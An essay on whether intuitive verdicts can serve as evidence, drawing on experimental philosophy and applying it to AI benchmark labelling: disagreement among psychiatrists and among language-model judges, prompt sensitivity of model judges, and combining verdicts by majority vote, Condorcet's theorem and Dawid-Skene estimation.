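Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch reject the premise that philosophers use intuitive verdicts as evidence. In *X-Phi without Intuitions?*, Cappelen argues that philosophers give reasons for their verdicts and other philosophers assess those reasons. One of his examples is a story by Stewart Cohen (1999). Mary and John are at an airport and need to know whether their flight stops in Chicago, where they have an important meeting. Another passenger looks at his itinerary and says he knows that it does. Mary and John worry about a misprint and agree that he doesn't really know.

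Cohen reasons through the question of who is right. He considers, for example, what would follow if the passenger's easier standard were correct. Mary and John would then have to say that they know the plane stops in Chicago but still need to check, which sounds wrong. Cohen had thought about such problems for years, and Cappelen sees no reason why a survey of undergraduates' quick reactions should affect Cohen's argument.

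But reasons can depend on intuitions too. In the passage Cappelen quotes, Cohen rejects what Mary and John would have to say, writing, "To my ear, it is hard to make sense of that claim." If the remark sounds fine to a third of careful listeners, Cohen faces the same problem one step later in his argument. Feltz and Cokely reply similarly, mentioning philosophers who disagree about whether a person can be free if somebody else has implanted all his motives. Both sides offer arguments and keep their original intuitions.

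Ichikawa agrees with Cappelen that philosophers do not usually argue from facts about their own minds. Gettier's evidence was that Smith lacks knowledge, not that it seemed so to Gettier. But Ichikawa thinks this leaves much of the restrictionist argument unanswered, since a judgement can be unreliable whether or not anyone calls it an intuition. If the order of the stories affects whether philosophers judge that Charles knows, those philosophers have a problem even if they also give reasons for their judgement.

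Cappelen answers that filling in a questionnaire is not doing philosophy, so even order effects on philosophers' survey answers would reveal nothing about their considered arguments. Restrictionists do need evidence that the effects persist after careful thought. Horvath cites studies in which more reflective participants were no less susceptible to irrelevant influences. This is some evidence against Cappelen, but a reflective person answering a questionnaire is doing something very different from Cohen, who worked on one problem for years.

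### Whether the surveys reveal a serious fault

John Bengson (2013) doubts that survey answers report people's intuitions. A participant might say that Charles knows the temperature because she is guessing, or because she thinks the researchers want that answer, even though it doesn't seem to her that he knows. The usual reply, as Horvath explains, is that people can rarely tell by introspection whether an answer expresses a genuine intuition. If survey participants can't tell, philosophers probably can't either, so they couldn't be sure that their own verdicts express genuine intuitions. This reply is effective against anyone who uses Bengson's distinction to protect philosophical practice, but it doesn't prove that intuitions vary, because the variation might still come from answers that express no intuition.

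Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) accepts that framing influences some moral verdicts but argues that the effects are too small to make moral intuitions unreliable. She focuses on how likely the framing is to determine a person's verdict. The yes/no replication of Truetemp illustrates her point. The share who said that Charles knows rose from 39% when his story came first to 57% when it followed Dave's. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, about 18 people in 100 would change their verdict with the order, and 82 would give the same verdict either way.

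A restrictionist can accept these figures and still worry. Those 18 people are enough to change which side has the majority, and a philosopher who has read the stories in only one order cannot tell whether she is one of them. The other 82 people are not necessarily right either. On the same assumption, 39 of them would always say that Charles knows and 43 would always deny it. Demaree-Cotton's reasoning shows that framing alone may cause few errors, but it does not resolve this larger disagreement.

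### Whether people can spot the faulty verdicts

Weinberg argues, for several reasons, that philosophers cannot find these faults without experiments. One is that they mostly talk to people like themselves. He recalls the film critic Pauline Kael, who said she knew only one person who had voted for Nixon in 1972. The election result showed how unusual her acquaintances were, but philosophers get no such result for their cases. Another is that people do not notice when the order of two stories or the font of a text influences them. Philosophers are also likely to overrate their ability to catch mistakes, because they remember the ones they caught without knowing how many they missed.

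Wright's study suggests that confidence could help identify stable verdicts. Her participants gave much the same verdicts on clear cases, such as those of Karen and Dave, whatever they had read before, and they were more confident about these than about the Charles case. People may therefore have some sense of which verdicts are likely to change, so a philosopher could treat her own lack of confidence as a warning.

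This is useful, but it is as much a concession as an objection, because a philosopher who sets aside her hesitant verdicts is restricting her use of intuitions in response to an experiment. The verdicts that pass the test also tend to be less useful for choosing between theories, since hardly any theory of knowledge gives the wrong answer about Karen. And confidence is a better guide to whether a verdict is unstable than to whether people disagree about it. In the Ship of Theseus survey, people who chose different boats were mostly confident, so someone who trusted confidence would have to accept both answers.

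### Whether the doubt spreads too far

Timothy Williamson fears that the restrictionist argument leads to a general scepticism about judgement. We use the same ability to decide whether Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket as we do to decide whether a colleague knows that a meeting has moved. Experiments that discredit the first judgement may also discredit the second, and scientists rely on such judgements too.

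Weinberg (2007) answers that the trouble with intuitions is error that we cannot detect or correct. Fallibility alone is not the trouble, because everything people rely on is fallible. He calls a source of evidence "hopeful" if we are good at detecting and correcting its mistakes. Sight is hopeful, because someone who misreads a thermometer can look again, fetch a second thermometer or ask a friend. Similarly, Feltz and Cokely point out that people who tend to underestimate how long a job will take can learn to double their estimates, because a clock later shows how long it took. Nothing comparable shows whether free will is compatible with determinism. If Smith's case seems to be one of ignorance, a philosopher can consult other intuitions, but these may have the same fault.

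Weinberg also limits the challenge to intuitions about "esoteric, unusual, farfetched, or generally outlandish" cases, which would exempt the judgement about the colleague. Cappelen objects that strangeness is a poor sign of difficulty. If two pink elephants are in his office and a third comes in, everyone will correctly judge that there are three. Some ordinary cases, however, have occupied philosophers for decades. Horvath suggests picking out the suspect judgements by their use instead. Philosophers typically use a case to establish what is possible or necessary, which people seldom do with everyday judgements. This seems a better boundary, although it does not explain why a judgement should become less reliable when a philosopher uses it for a more ambitious purpose.

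Brown (2013), in *Intuitions, evidence and hopefulness*, concludes that experimental philosophers had not yet shown how their results threaten philosophical intuitions in particular. Weinberg later accepted, partly because of her arguments, that his 2007 principle was too strong. In his revised view, the need to detect and correct errors increases with the actual risk of error and the damage an error would do to the conclusion. This need is also greater in fields that accept merely probable evidence than in fields that demand near certainty, such as mathematics.

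The revised argument is more plausible because it no longer counts against every source that lacks an independent check. It also explains why philosophers' use of cases deserves special attention. You may miss a meeting if a colleague wrongly thinks you know about it, but if philosophers are wrong about Smith, they may have rejected a correct theory of knowledge because of a single case.

Some critics add that the argument undermines itself, since restrictionists presumably need intuitions to support their own principles about which evidence to trust. A restrictionist who rejected all intuitions could not answer this objection, but Feltz and Cokely reject only some, and they say they need little more than the logical point that two contradictory verdicts cannot both be true.

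### A minority with no known cause

Suppose researchers look for what distinguishes the 30 people in 100 who keep saying that Smith knows. They vary the order and wording of the story and compare cultures and personalities, but find that the verdicts don't vary with any of these. The restrictionist argument does not yet apply, because it requires verdicts that vary with something irrelevant to their truth, and here nobody knows what the verdicts vary with.

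The split still limits how reliable the verdicts can be. Knobe makes this point about the large cross-cultural survey of free will, whose participants split almost evenly. Whichever answer is correct, about half of them are wrong. In Smith's case, at least 30% are wrong, so a person picked at random has at best a 70% chance of being right. If the errors were independent, a philosopher who relied on her own verdicts about three such cases would have at best a 34% chance of being right about all of them.

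By Weinberg's standard, though, fallibility alone doesn't justify a restriction. A survey shows that some people are wrong about Smith, but not which ones. Something must differ between the 70 and the 30, and it may be relevant. The 30 may have overlooked how lucky Smith was, in which case the majority is right and the philosopher can explain the minority's mistake. Until somebody finds out what the difference is, she has no reason to assume that it supports her view.

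Machery has another argument that does not depend on the cause of the disagreement. He thinks that if the dissenters are as well informed and careful as the philosopher, it would be dogmatic of her to keep her verdict, so she should suspend judgement. A stable minority would then be enough to justify restriction. But the argument requires her to treat the dissenters as her equals on this question, and she might reasonably ask whether all 30 are.

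Ichikawa identifies another argument, which he calls the arbitrariness critique, in the early work of Weinberg, Nichols and Stich. If we had grown up elsewhere, we might have had different intuitions about knowledge, and the same method would have led us to different rules about what to believe. Ichikawa compares this with etiquette: he sends wedding invitations on paper because people around him do, and he would happily do otherwise in a society with other customs, but few people are as relaxed about the rules for forming beliefs.

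A stable minority could support this argument even if nobody had made a mistake, because it would show that people's intuitions really differ. Ichikawa replies that our rules are arbitrary only if we choose them by our intuitions. If we have reasons for valuing knowledge, we still have those reasons when other people have different intuitions. He also endorses Ernest Sosa's suggestion that we can value both what we call knowledge and what another group calls knowledge. This works for valuing, but we cannot follow both standards when they conflict about whether to believe something.

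Weinberg's moderate proposals handle the unexplained minority best. He suggests that a case should be trusted until somebody suspects it, but that sincere dissent should be almost enough to create suspicion and send both sides to gather evidence. The 30 dissenters would then justify a test, and the philosopher could no longer call her verdict obvious. If the tests revealed no fault, she could still count Smith's case against a theory, but she should give it less weight than a case on which only two people in 100 disagree, and be slower to treat it as a refutation on its own.

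### If each person has both intuitions

The calculation changes if everyone has both intuitions about Smith, as Knobe's hypothesis about long-disputed questions would imply. Each person then has one true intuition and one false one, so half of all the intuitions are false, even if 90 of 100 people settle on the same verdict. A large majority would not make the intuitions more reliable, because it would show only how people tend to resolve the conflict.

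However, the errors would be easier to detect, because someone who feels drawn to both answers can tell without a survey that one of her intuitions must be wrong. This weakens the premise that nobody can tell which verdicts are wrong, at least for people who notice the conflict before they answer. It also suggests that order effects may occur because Dave's story leaves both intuitions about Charles in place and changes only which one determines the answer. The verdict would then be unstable even though the intuitions were stable, and a philosopher should distrust the forced choice more than a report that both answers have some appeal.

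According to Knobe, findings that intuitions are unstable usually lead philosophers to ask whether they should give up a method, whereas findings that intuitions conflict lead them to ask where each one comes from, which could help them decide between the conflicting intuitions. Some researchers attribute compatibilist answers about free will to confusion, and others say the same about incompatibilist answers. If either group is right, philosophers could discount one intuition and keep the other, whereas a restrictionist would set both aside. Knobe does not claim that such arguments succeed.

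Explanations that appeal to confusion are most convincing when researchers can identify the confusion independently. Participants who think determinism means their wishes make no difference to what they do have misunderstood the story, and researchers can discover this by asking them. Asking would not help with the woman who sang quietly after midnight, because neither intuition about her has to come from a misunderstanding.

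## Whether experts or language models can replace divided evaluators

Most of the people whose verdicts varied in these experiments had no training in philosophy, so a philosopher might keep using the method of cases but with different judges. Benchmark builders do something similar when they replace crowd workers with psychiatrists, or human evaluators with a language model. The new panel may well agree where the old one did not, but its agreement is useful only if the new judges are better at the task. A panel can also agree because somebody picked people who think alike.

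### The expertise defence

According to the expertise defence, trained philosophers judge cases more reliably than laypeople, so variation among laypeople is no reason to restrict philosophers' use of their own verdicts. Timothy Williamson and others compare philosophers with mathematicians, physicists and lawyers. Physicists, for example, do not give up a theory because undergraduates have different hunches about falling bodies. When the defence became popular, around 2010, nearly all the experiments had used laypeople, mostly American undergraduates, so the defence, if correct, would have made most of the evidence irrelevant.

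Horvath, who supported this defence in 2010 but has since turned against it, points out that it requires philosophers to be better than laypeople at judging hypothetical cases in their own field, not just to know more philosophy. They could be masters, whose verdicts are far superior to a layperson's throughout the field, as a chess master's are. Or they could merely be immune, meaning they share the layperson's concepts but are less easily swayed by distractions such as the order of the cases.

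*Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander 2010) draws on psychological research into how people become experts. This research found that people are generally bad at telling who will develop expertise and under what circumstances, so philosophers should not simply assume that their training has worked. It also found that experts need feedback. In the fields where they reliably outperform novices, such as weather forecasting, livestock judging and chess, trainees judge a vast number of cases and soon find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight, and learning them takes about ten years of serious play. A philosophy student judges far fewer cases, and nobody can show her afterwards whether she judged them correctly.

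Gonnerman and colleagues concluded that philosophers have no good evidence for the skill they claim. Steve Clarke (2013) went further, arguing that philosophers are very unlikely to have accurate professional intuitions, because researchers had found such intuitions only in fields with clear, reliable and timely feedback.

Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, replies that those fields are a poor sample. The research mostly concerns interventions, sorting things into preset categories, and predictions, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. A nurse who expects a heart attack can wait to see whether it happens. Philosophers with rival accounts of knowledge are trying to understand what people have when they know something, and they do not make different predictions. Bach also says that experts in some other tasks, which he thinks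 are closer to philosophical theorising, depend less on direct feedback.

This is a good objection to Clarke, whose argument depends on philosophy resembling the fields that researchers have studied, but it helps the expertise defence less. Building a theory of knowledge may be very different from forecasting the weather, but deciding whether Smith knows looks a lot like sorting a case into one of two preset categories. Even if philosophers can acquire the skill without feedback, someone still has to show that they have it.

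### Philosophers as judges

Researchers have since tested philosophers directly. The researchers have no answer key for the philosophers' verdicts, so Horvath proposes that mastery requires, at a minimum, verdicts that differ greatly from laypeople's. The gap is enormous in chess, where an average club player has about a 0.6% chance of beating an international master.

Nobody has found anything similar in philosophy. In a 2012 study by Machery, 83.9% of philosophers of language and 76.9% of laypeople gave Kripke's answer about Gödel and Schmidt, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022) compared the two groups on six thought experiments and found significant differences on three, but the groups' average ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint for only one.

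Horvath's requirement is harsher than it looks, because if most laypeople already judge a case correctly, even perfect judges would differ from them only moderately. But the results do show that philosophers disagree among themselves. Replacing Machery's laypeople with his philosophers of language would only have reduced the minority from 23% to 16%. Horvath and Wiegmann (2016) found that specialists in the theory of knowledge were fairly polarised over stories like the one about Suzy and the imitation barns. On average, they called such cases knowledge, contrary to the textbooks.

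There is more evidence about immunity, and most of it suggests that experts lack it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to ethicists and laypeople in different orders, and the order affected both groups equally. They replicated the result in 2015. Making participants reflect did not reduce the effect, and it was no smaller among those who said they already knew the cases and had a settled opinion. This partly answers Kauppinen's complaint that surveys collect only surface intuitions, although he recommends conversation and these participants reflected alone over a questionnaire.

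Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested moral philosophers for five well-known framing effects and found them susceptible overall. In a story about responding to an epidemic, their answers depended on whether the text gave the number of people who would live or the number who would die. But similar rewording of the answer options in a trolley-style story did not affect them. Löhr (2019) asked philosophers and laypeople about a machine that would give you a lifetime of perfectly convincing happy experiences. 29% of the philosophers answered inconsistently across versions of the story, and laypeople were somewhat less consistent.

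Horvath calls intuitive expertise largely a myth. He accepts that philosophers may be immune to a particular influence on a particular case, but these exceptions are hard to predict without an experiment. Philosophers therefore can't cite their expertise to avoid the testing that restrictionists ask for.

Counting philosophers' opinions does not avoid this problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* describes a 100-question survey of the profession by Bourget and Chalmers. In six English-speaking countries, it targeted all regular faculty in philosophy departments that grant bachelor's degrees and have at least four members, which defines experts by their jobs. Such a survey is a good way to find out how philosophers divide, but a majority view is evidence for an answer only if people with the job are better than others at finding the right one.

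### Skill or selection

Philosophers do judge some cases differently from everyone else. Starmans and Friedman (2020) compared 204 philosophers with 336 laypeople and 1,581 academics from seven other disciplines. Both other groups attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers did not, so advanced education and a research career can't explain the philosophers' verdicts. Starmans and Friedman suggested that philosophers may have picked up an esoteric concept of knowledge in a kind of echo chamber.

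This seems to conflict with the 23-country survey, in which the majority gave the philosophers' answer, but the choice of cases may explain part of the difference. Non-philosophers in Starmans and Friedman's study attributed knowledge when the evidence in the story was genuine and denied it when the evidence only appeared to be good.

*Not Esoteric, Just Fallible* presents the same data as a sign of philosophers' skill. When the person in the story believed something false, no philosopher said that she knew it, but 52% of laypeople and 29% of the other academics did. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that you cannot know what is false, so the philosophers were right here. Some of the gap may come from the answer choices, since people who say that someone "knows" a falsehood prefer "only thinks she knows" when it is offered. Philosophers who use "know" more carefully in easy cases could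 still be wrong about hard ones, and the paper accepts that they may be wrong about Gettier cases with genuine evidence.

A difference could also arise without anyone learning anything. Suppose 100 students take a first course in philosophy and 70 of them deny that Smith knows. The subject makes more sense to those 70, and 50 of them become philosophers, as do 10 of the other 30. Among the 60 philosophers, 83% then deny that Smith knows, although nobody has changed their mind. To check for this, researchers would have to record students' verdicts before the first course and follow those who leave as well as those who stay.

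Training can also change verdicts without improving them. *Not Esoteric, Just Fallible* proposes giving other academics some philosophical training and seeing whether they come to agree with philosophers. If they did, the paper argues, we could conclude that the philosophers' verdicts were plausible, because academics are critically minded and unlikely to be indoctrinated. That is a strong assumption. A safer experiment would randomly assign people to a teacher who argues that Smith knows or to one who argues that he doesn't. If each group came to agree with its teacher, that would be evidence only that teachers are persuasive. It would be much better evidence of skill if both groups moved towards the same verdict, including on new cases, and became less sensitive to the order of the stories.

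According to *Forming Impressions*, much of philosophy consists of philosophers talking each other into what they consider better intuitions, and this doesn't require anyone to count as an expert. If so, a benchmark builder with a divided panel could keep the original evaluators, give them the specialists' arguments, and let them judge again.

### Psychiatrists as judges of chatbot replies

A psychiatrist who rates a chatbot's reply to an invented message never finds out whether such a reply would have helped. This weakens the case for replacing a divided panel with psychiatrists, even though they seem a more promising replacement because they treat real patients. Bach also lists clinical psychiatry among the fields where experts generally do no better than novices, although the research behind that claim concerns predictions about patients.

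The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed poorly on all eight scales. When psychiatrists A and C rated the same reply on the same scale, A's rating was higher 52% of the time and C's only 15%. Carelessness alone would have produced differences in both directions about equally often. On average, A scored the replies 1.69 points higher than C on boundaries and 1.24 points higher on empathy.

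In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A always asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed harmless replies even if they offered little else. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. C thought that a reply could suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another. Because a chatbot has no information about how isolated a user is or whom she could consult, C wanted it to be explicit about its limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied coherent but incompatible clinical frameworks.

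The interviews explain the boundaries ratings very well, but they are weaker evidence about the other scales. The psychiatrists explained their ratings only after finishing them, and with one person per framework, nobody can separate C's clinical outlook from C's habits as a rater. The paper is also inconsistent about the two harm scales. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats C's high scores for the severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78) as a sign that C saw the most harm and was therefore consistently strict. If 5 was the best score, C saw the least harm and was strict only about quality.

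The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries more likely reflect a constant difference in standards than opposite reactions to the same replies. Jafari and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of −0.203 for boundaries, and infer that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. But three raters who gave every reply a 4, a 3 and a 2 respectively would get an alpha of about −0.5 without reacting to the replies at all, and C gave nearly every reply a 2.

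The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies concerning ADHD. The average deviation was 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Benchmark builders who hire specialists to judge the most dangerous conversations may therefore find that the specialists disagree most about them. Jafari and colleagues had no lay raters, who might have disagreed even more.

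A different trio could easily have agreed more. Three psychiatrists with A's outlook would have judged that most replies set adequate boundaries, and three with C's outlook would have judged that hardly any did. Either panel would have shown respectable agreement, and the benchmark builder could not have known that it resulted from which psychiatrists were recruited.

### Language models as judges

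Language models are cheap and can apply the same written standard to thousands of items. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three language models received OpenAI's full model specification, which sets out how the company's models should behave, and judged whether 5,000 replies from OpenAI models complied with it. A judge flagged a reply by calling it non-compliant or ambiguous.

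| Judge | Developer | Replies flagged | Replies on which it disagreed with both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | 48.1% | about 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 36.5% | about 9% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 35.5% | about 14% |

The last column is calculated from how often each pair of judges agreed. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of the replies and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. All three pairs agree when the judges are unanimous, but only one pair agrees when they split two to one, so the judges must have been unanimous on about 58% of the replies and split on the other 42%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

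Claude flagged the most replies, but on about 10% of all replies, o3 objected and Claude did not. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, but Claude flagged it for leaving out two well-established theories. Another reply used a simplified example to explain how banks assess loans. Claude accepted it as educational, but o3 treated it as financial advice that needed a disclaimer. Psychiatrists A and C had similarly disagreed about how explicitly a chatbot must state what it is not.

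Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the specification, not to oversight. They designed the requests to force a choice between two values, so the judges would probably agree more often on everyday questions. A reply can also comply with a company's rules and still be unacceptable, if the rule it follows is bad.

A panel of models also needs a rule for combining its verdicts. Zhang and colleagues measured how often all five of the OpenAI models they tested broke the specification. Among the scenarios that divided those models most, this happened in 9.7% by majority vote of the judges, but in 49.4% if an objection from any judge was enough.

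Using a single model as judge avoids split votes, but the results then depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether six models' replies to 400 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, were harmful. The model judged all the replies under each of 12 sets of instructions, which shared one definition of harm. Some asked it to assess each claim separately, others asked it to judge the reply as a whole, and some told it that it was an experienced expert.

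The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, depending on the instructions. Most of this variation came from wording alone, since the figure ranged from 13.3% to 33.3% across three sets of instructions that asked for the same procedure and gave the judge the same kind of expert role. The highest figure came from instructions that described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist". Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged its own replies. With one wording it rated itself safer than GLM-5 (4.8% harmful against 8.3%), and with another less safe (16.8% against 15.0%).

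The judge ran at a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so running it again with the same instructions would probably have produced nearly the same verdicts. Repeating a question can show whether a human evaluator is wavering, but it would have made this judge's verdicts look far more stable than they were. Researchers who use a model judge also need to vary the wording of the instructions.

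The wording mattered most for requests that involved copyright, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the total, but they would account for about four fifths of the overall effect if the largest changes in every category came from the same instructions. Xinran Zhang suggests that it is debatable whether such replies, for example a paraphrase of a protected text, are harmful. Harassment showed no variation, but only because the judge found no harmful replies in that category under any wording.

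Xinran Zhang collected no human verdicts, so nobody can tell which of the 12 sets of instructions came closest to people's standards. Human verdicts would also be needed to find out whether a model judge captures a minority view or only the majority's. Suppose 100 people judge 50 replies and accept each one by 70 to 30. A model that accepts all 50 agrees with the majority every time, but its verdicts don't show that anyone objected. Three models that split two to one on every reply come closer to the human split, but their reasons for splitting may differ from those of the 30 dissenters.

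A proper test would include items on which people agree and items on which they disagree to varying degrees. Researchers could then check whether the models split more often on the items that split people, and whether the dissenting model gives the same reasons as the dissenting people. They could also compare the models' verdicts with all the verdicts that each person considers reasonable. Measuring agreement with the majority label can't replace these checks, because a judge that couldn't identify where people disagree would score just as high.

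### What a specialist can settle

An expert can settle a dispute by showing the other evaluators evidence they would accept as decisive. Suppose a reply tells a healthy adult that it is safe to take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, and 30 of 100 lay evaluators find this acceptable. A pharmacist can show them a reference that gives the usual maximum as 4 grams, so they don't have to trust the pharmacist's intuition. The 30 disagreed because they were wrong about the dose, not because they had a different standard of acceptability, and most would presumably admit the mistake once they saw the reference. A language model could also settle the dispute if it cited the right reference and somebody checked it.

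Now suppose the reply gives the correct maximum dose, but the user has also written that she sees no point in going on. The evaluators must decide whether the reply should have mentioned a dose at all, how warmly it should have responded to her, and whether it should have reminded her that she was talking to a machine. Clinical experience helps because a psychiatrist may notice a risk that others miss, and the others may change their verdicts when she explains it. But psychiatrists A, B and C could all recognise the risk and still disagree about the reply, and they could not look up whose priority should come first. A benchmark builder may have good reasons to adopt A's standard for such items, but she would be choosing a standard and should give those reasons instead of citing A's qualifications.

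## Combining verdicts into one answer

A benchmark builder who has no better judges can keep the divided panel and combine its verdicts. Most builders record the majority label. Whether this is reasonable depends on what they want the label to represent, which could be a fact independent of the evaluators, a community's shared standard, or a population's collective choice. A persistent minority means something different in each case.

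### What a majority label can stand for

If a label records a fact, such as whether a healthy adult can safely take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, the correct label doesn't depend on how evaluators vote. Either the minority or the majority is mistaken, and a reference book may show which.

What counts as a rude reply in Britain depends on British people as a group, so both newcomers and lifelong residents can misjudge it. The analytic reading treats concepts in much the same way. If a label stands for a shared standard, dissenters may have misapplied it, or they may belong to a community with a different standard. There may also be no shared standard for the majority to report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes can be right or wrong about social facts like these only if the facts were in place before the vote, so a panel cannot claim to have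 discovered a standard that its own vote created.

If a label records a collective choice, as an election result does, the dissenters may have wanted a different outcome rather than made a mistake. The questions to ask are then whether the right people voted and whether their votes counted equally.

The wording of the question can determine which of these an evaluator has in mind. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union in *Jury Theorems*. Asking voters which outcome they prefer invites a wish, while asking which is better for the country invites a judgement that could be false. The question on the ballot was what the country "should" do, which people can interpret either way. "Is this reply acceptable?" is just as ambiguous. An evaluator could take it to mean "Does it meet the clinical guideline?", "Would most people here find it all right?"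 or "Do you want the chatbot to send it?"

Asking evaluators whether most people would accept a reply can hide the minority's disagreement. If all 100 evaluators know that about 70 of them would accept the reply, all 100 can truthfully answer yes, and the data won't show the 30 or so who would reject it.

Counting votes also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 70 users would find a reply slightly helpful and 30 would find it deeply upsetting. The reply wins the vote, but a builder who cares about the users' welfare might reasonably reject it.

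### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority about a fact is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of evaluators, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each evaluator has the same probability p of being right, and their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

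P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k evaluators are right. With p = 0.7 and three evaluators, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five evaluators the figure is 83.7%, and with 25 it is about 98%. The theorem states that if p is above one half, the probability keeps rising with the size of the panel and approaches certainty.

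Adding two evaluators to a panel of three can change the majority verdict only if the first three split two to one and both new evaluators side with the minority. They correct a wrong majority 9.3% of the time and overturn a right one 4.0% of the time, so the panel's accuracy rises by 5.3 points, from 78.4% to 83.7%.

If p is below one half, adding evaluators makes the majority less accurate. When each evaluator is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time in a panel of three and 31.7% in a panel of five.

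Evaluators' verdicts are hard to make independent. Even evaluators who never speak to each other can make the same mistakes, because they read the same reply, follow the same instructions and often have the same training. For example, a reply that cites a convincing but nonexistent study may fool most of them.

Suppose each evaluator is right 80% of the time on five items out of six, but only 20% of the time on the sixth, where the evidence is misleading. Each is still right 70% of the time overall. But a panel of three is right 76.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% if each evaluator were right 70% of the time on every item. A panel of five is right 79.5% of the time instead of 83.7%, and no panel, however large, can exceed 83.3%. On the misleading items, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong label, and the minority of about 20% is right. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a version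 of the theorem for such situations, in which larger groups still do better as long as helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones, but their accuracy levels off below 100%.

Discussion can help with misleading items, even though it gives the evaluators more influences in common. An evaluator who has searched for a cited study without finding it can tell the others, and an item that misled most of them becomes easy to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that discussion usually improves judgement for this reason, although a confident evaluator who is wrong can also persuade the rest.

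### The same numbers on a contested item

Suppose no fact settles whether a reply is acceptable, and 70% of a large population would accept it while 30% would reject it. The formula still works, but p is now the share of the population on one side. A random panel of three returns the larger group's verdict 78.4% of the time, and a panel of five does so 83.7% of the time. These figures measure how well a small panel represents the population. They are not evidence that the 70% are right.

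Such labels are unreliable even as a report of majority opinion. In a benchmark with 100 such items, each judged by its own random panel of three, about 22 labels would record the minority's verdict. About 37 of the panels would be unanimous, so those items would appear uncontested. Panels of 25 would reduce the number of minority labels to about two.

A larger panel does not help if it has the wrong mix of people. In the earlier two-group example, 85% of group A and 10% of group B accept the reply. If a is group A's share of the panel, the expected acceptance rate is 0.85a + 0.10(1 − a).

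| Group A's share of the panel | Acceptance rate | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | acceptable |
| 60% | 55% | acceptable |
| 50% | 47.5% | not acceptable |
| 20% | 25% | not acceptable |

The label flips when group A's share falls below about 53%. With small panels, the label can depend almost entirely on who is recruited. A panel of three people from group A would label the reply acceptable 94% of the time, compared with only 3% for a panel of three from group B.

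The right mix of evaluators depends on what the label represents. If it records a fact, the builder needs the people most likely to know that fact, whichever group they belong to. If it reports a community's standard, somebody has to specify which community, since groups A and B may be separate communities. If it represents a collective choice, the panel could mirror the chatbot's users. But if 80% of all users belong to group A and most of the people who send this kind of message belong to group B, it is not obvious which population the panel should mirror.

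### Weighting evaluators by their error rates

Simple majority voting can waste information when some evaluators are more accurate than others. If one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the builder would do better asking only the first. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that, if votes are independent, the most accurate rules weight each voter by her competence. A simple majority is best when everyone is equally competent and neither answer is favoured from the start.

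Benchmark builders rarely know how competent their evaluators are, because they have no answer key to check them against. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the answer key and the evaluators' error rates together. Their model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each evaluator has an error table, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. Given the true label, the evaluators' verdicts are independent. The estimation then alternates between labels and tables:

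1. Start with provisional labels. If 70% of the evaluators accepted an item, give it a 70% probability of being acceptable.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and estimate each evaluator's error table and the overall share of acceptable items.
3. Use the tables and the overall share to recalculate the probability that each item is acceptable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

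Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose half of all replies are acceptable and the current tables are as follows.

| True label | X accepts | Y accepts | Z accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Not acceptable | 60% | 60% | 5% |

X and Y accept a reply and Z rejects it. If the reply is acceptable, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If it is unacceptable, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.342. The reply is therefore unacceptable with probability 0.342 / (0.081 + 0.342), or about 81%. X and Y each accept 60% of unacceptable replies, so their acceptances are only weak evidence that a reply is acceptable.

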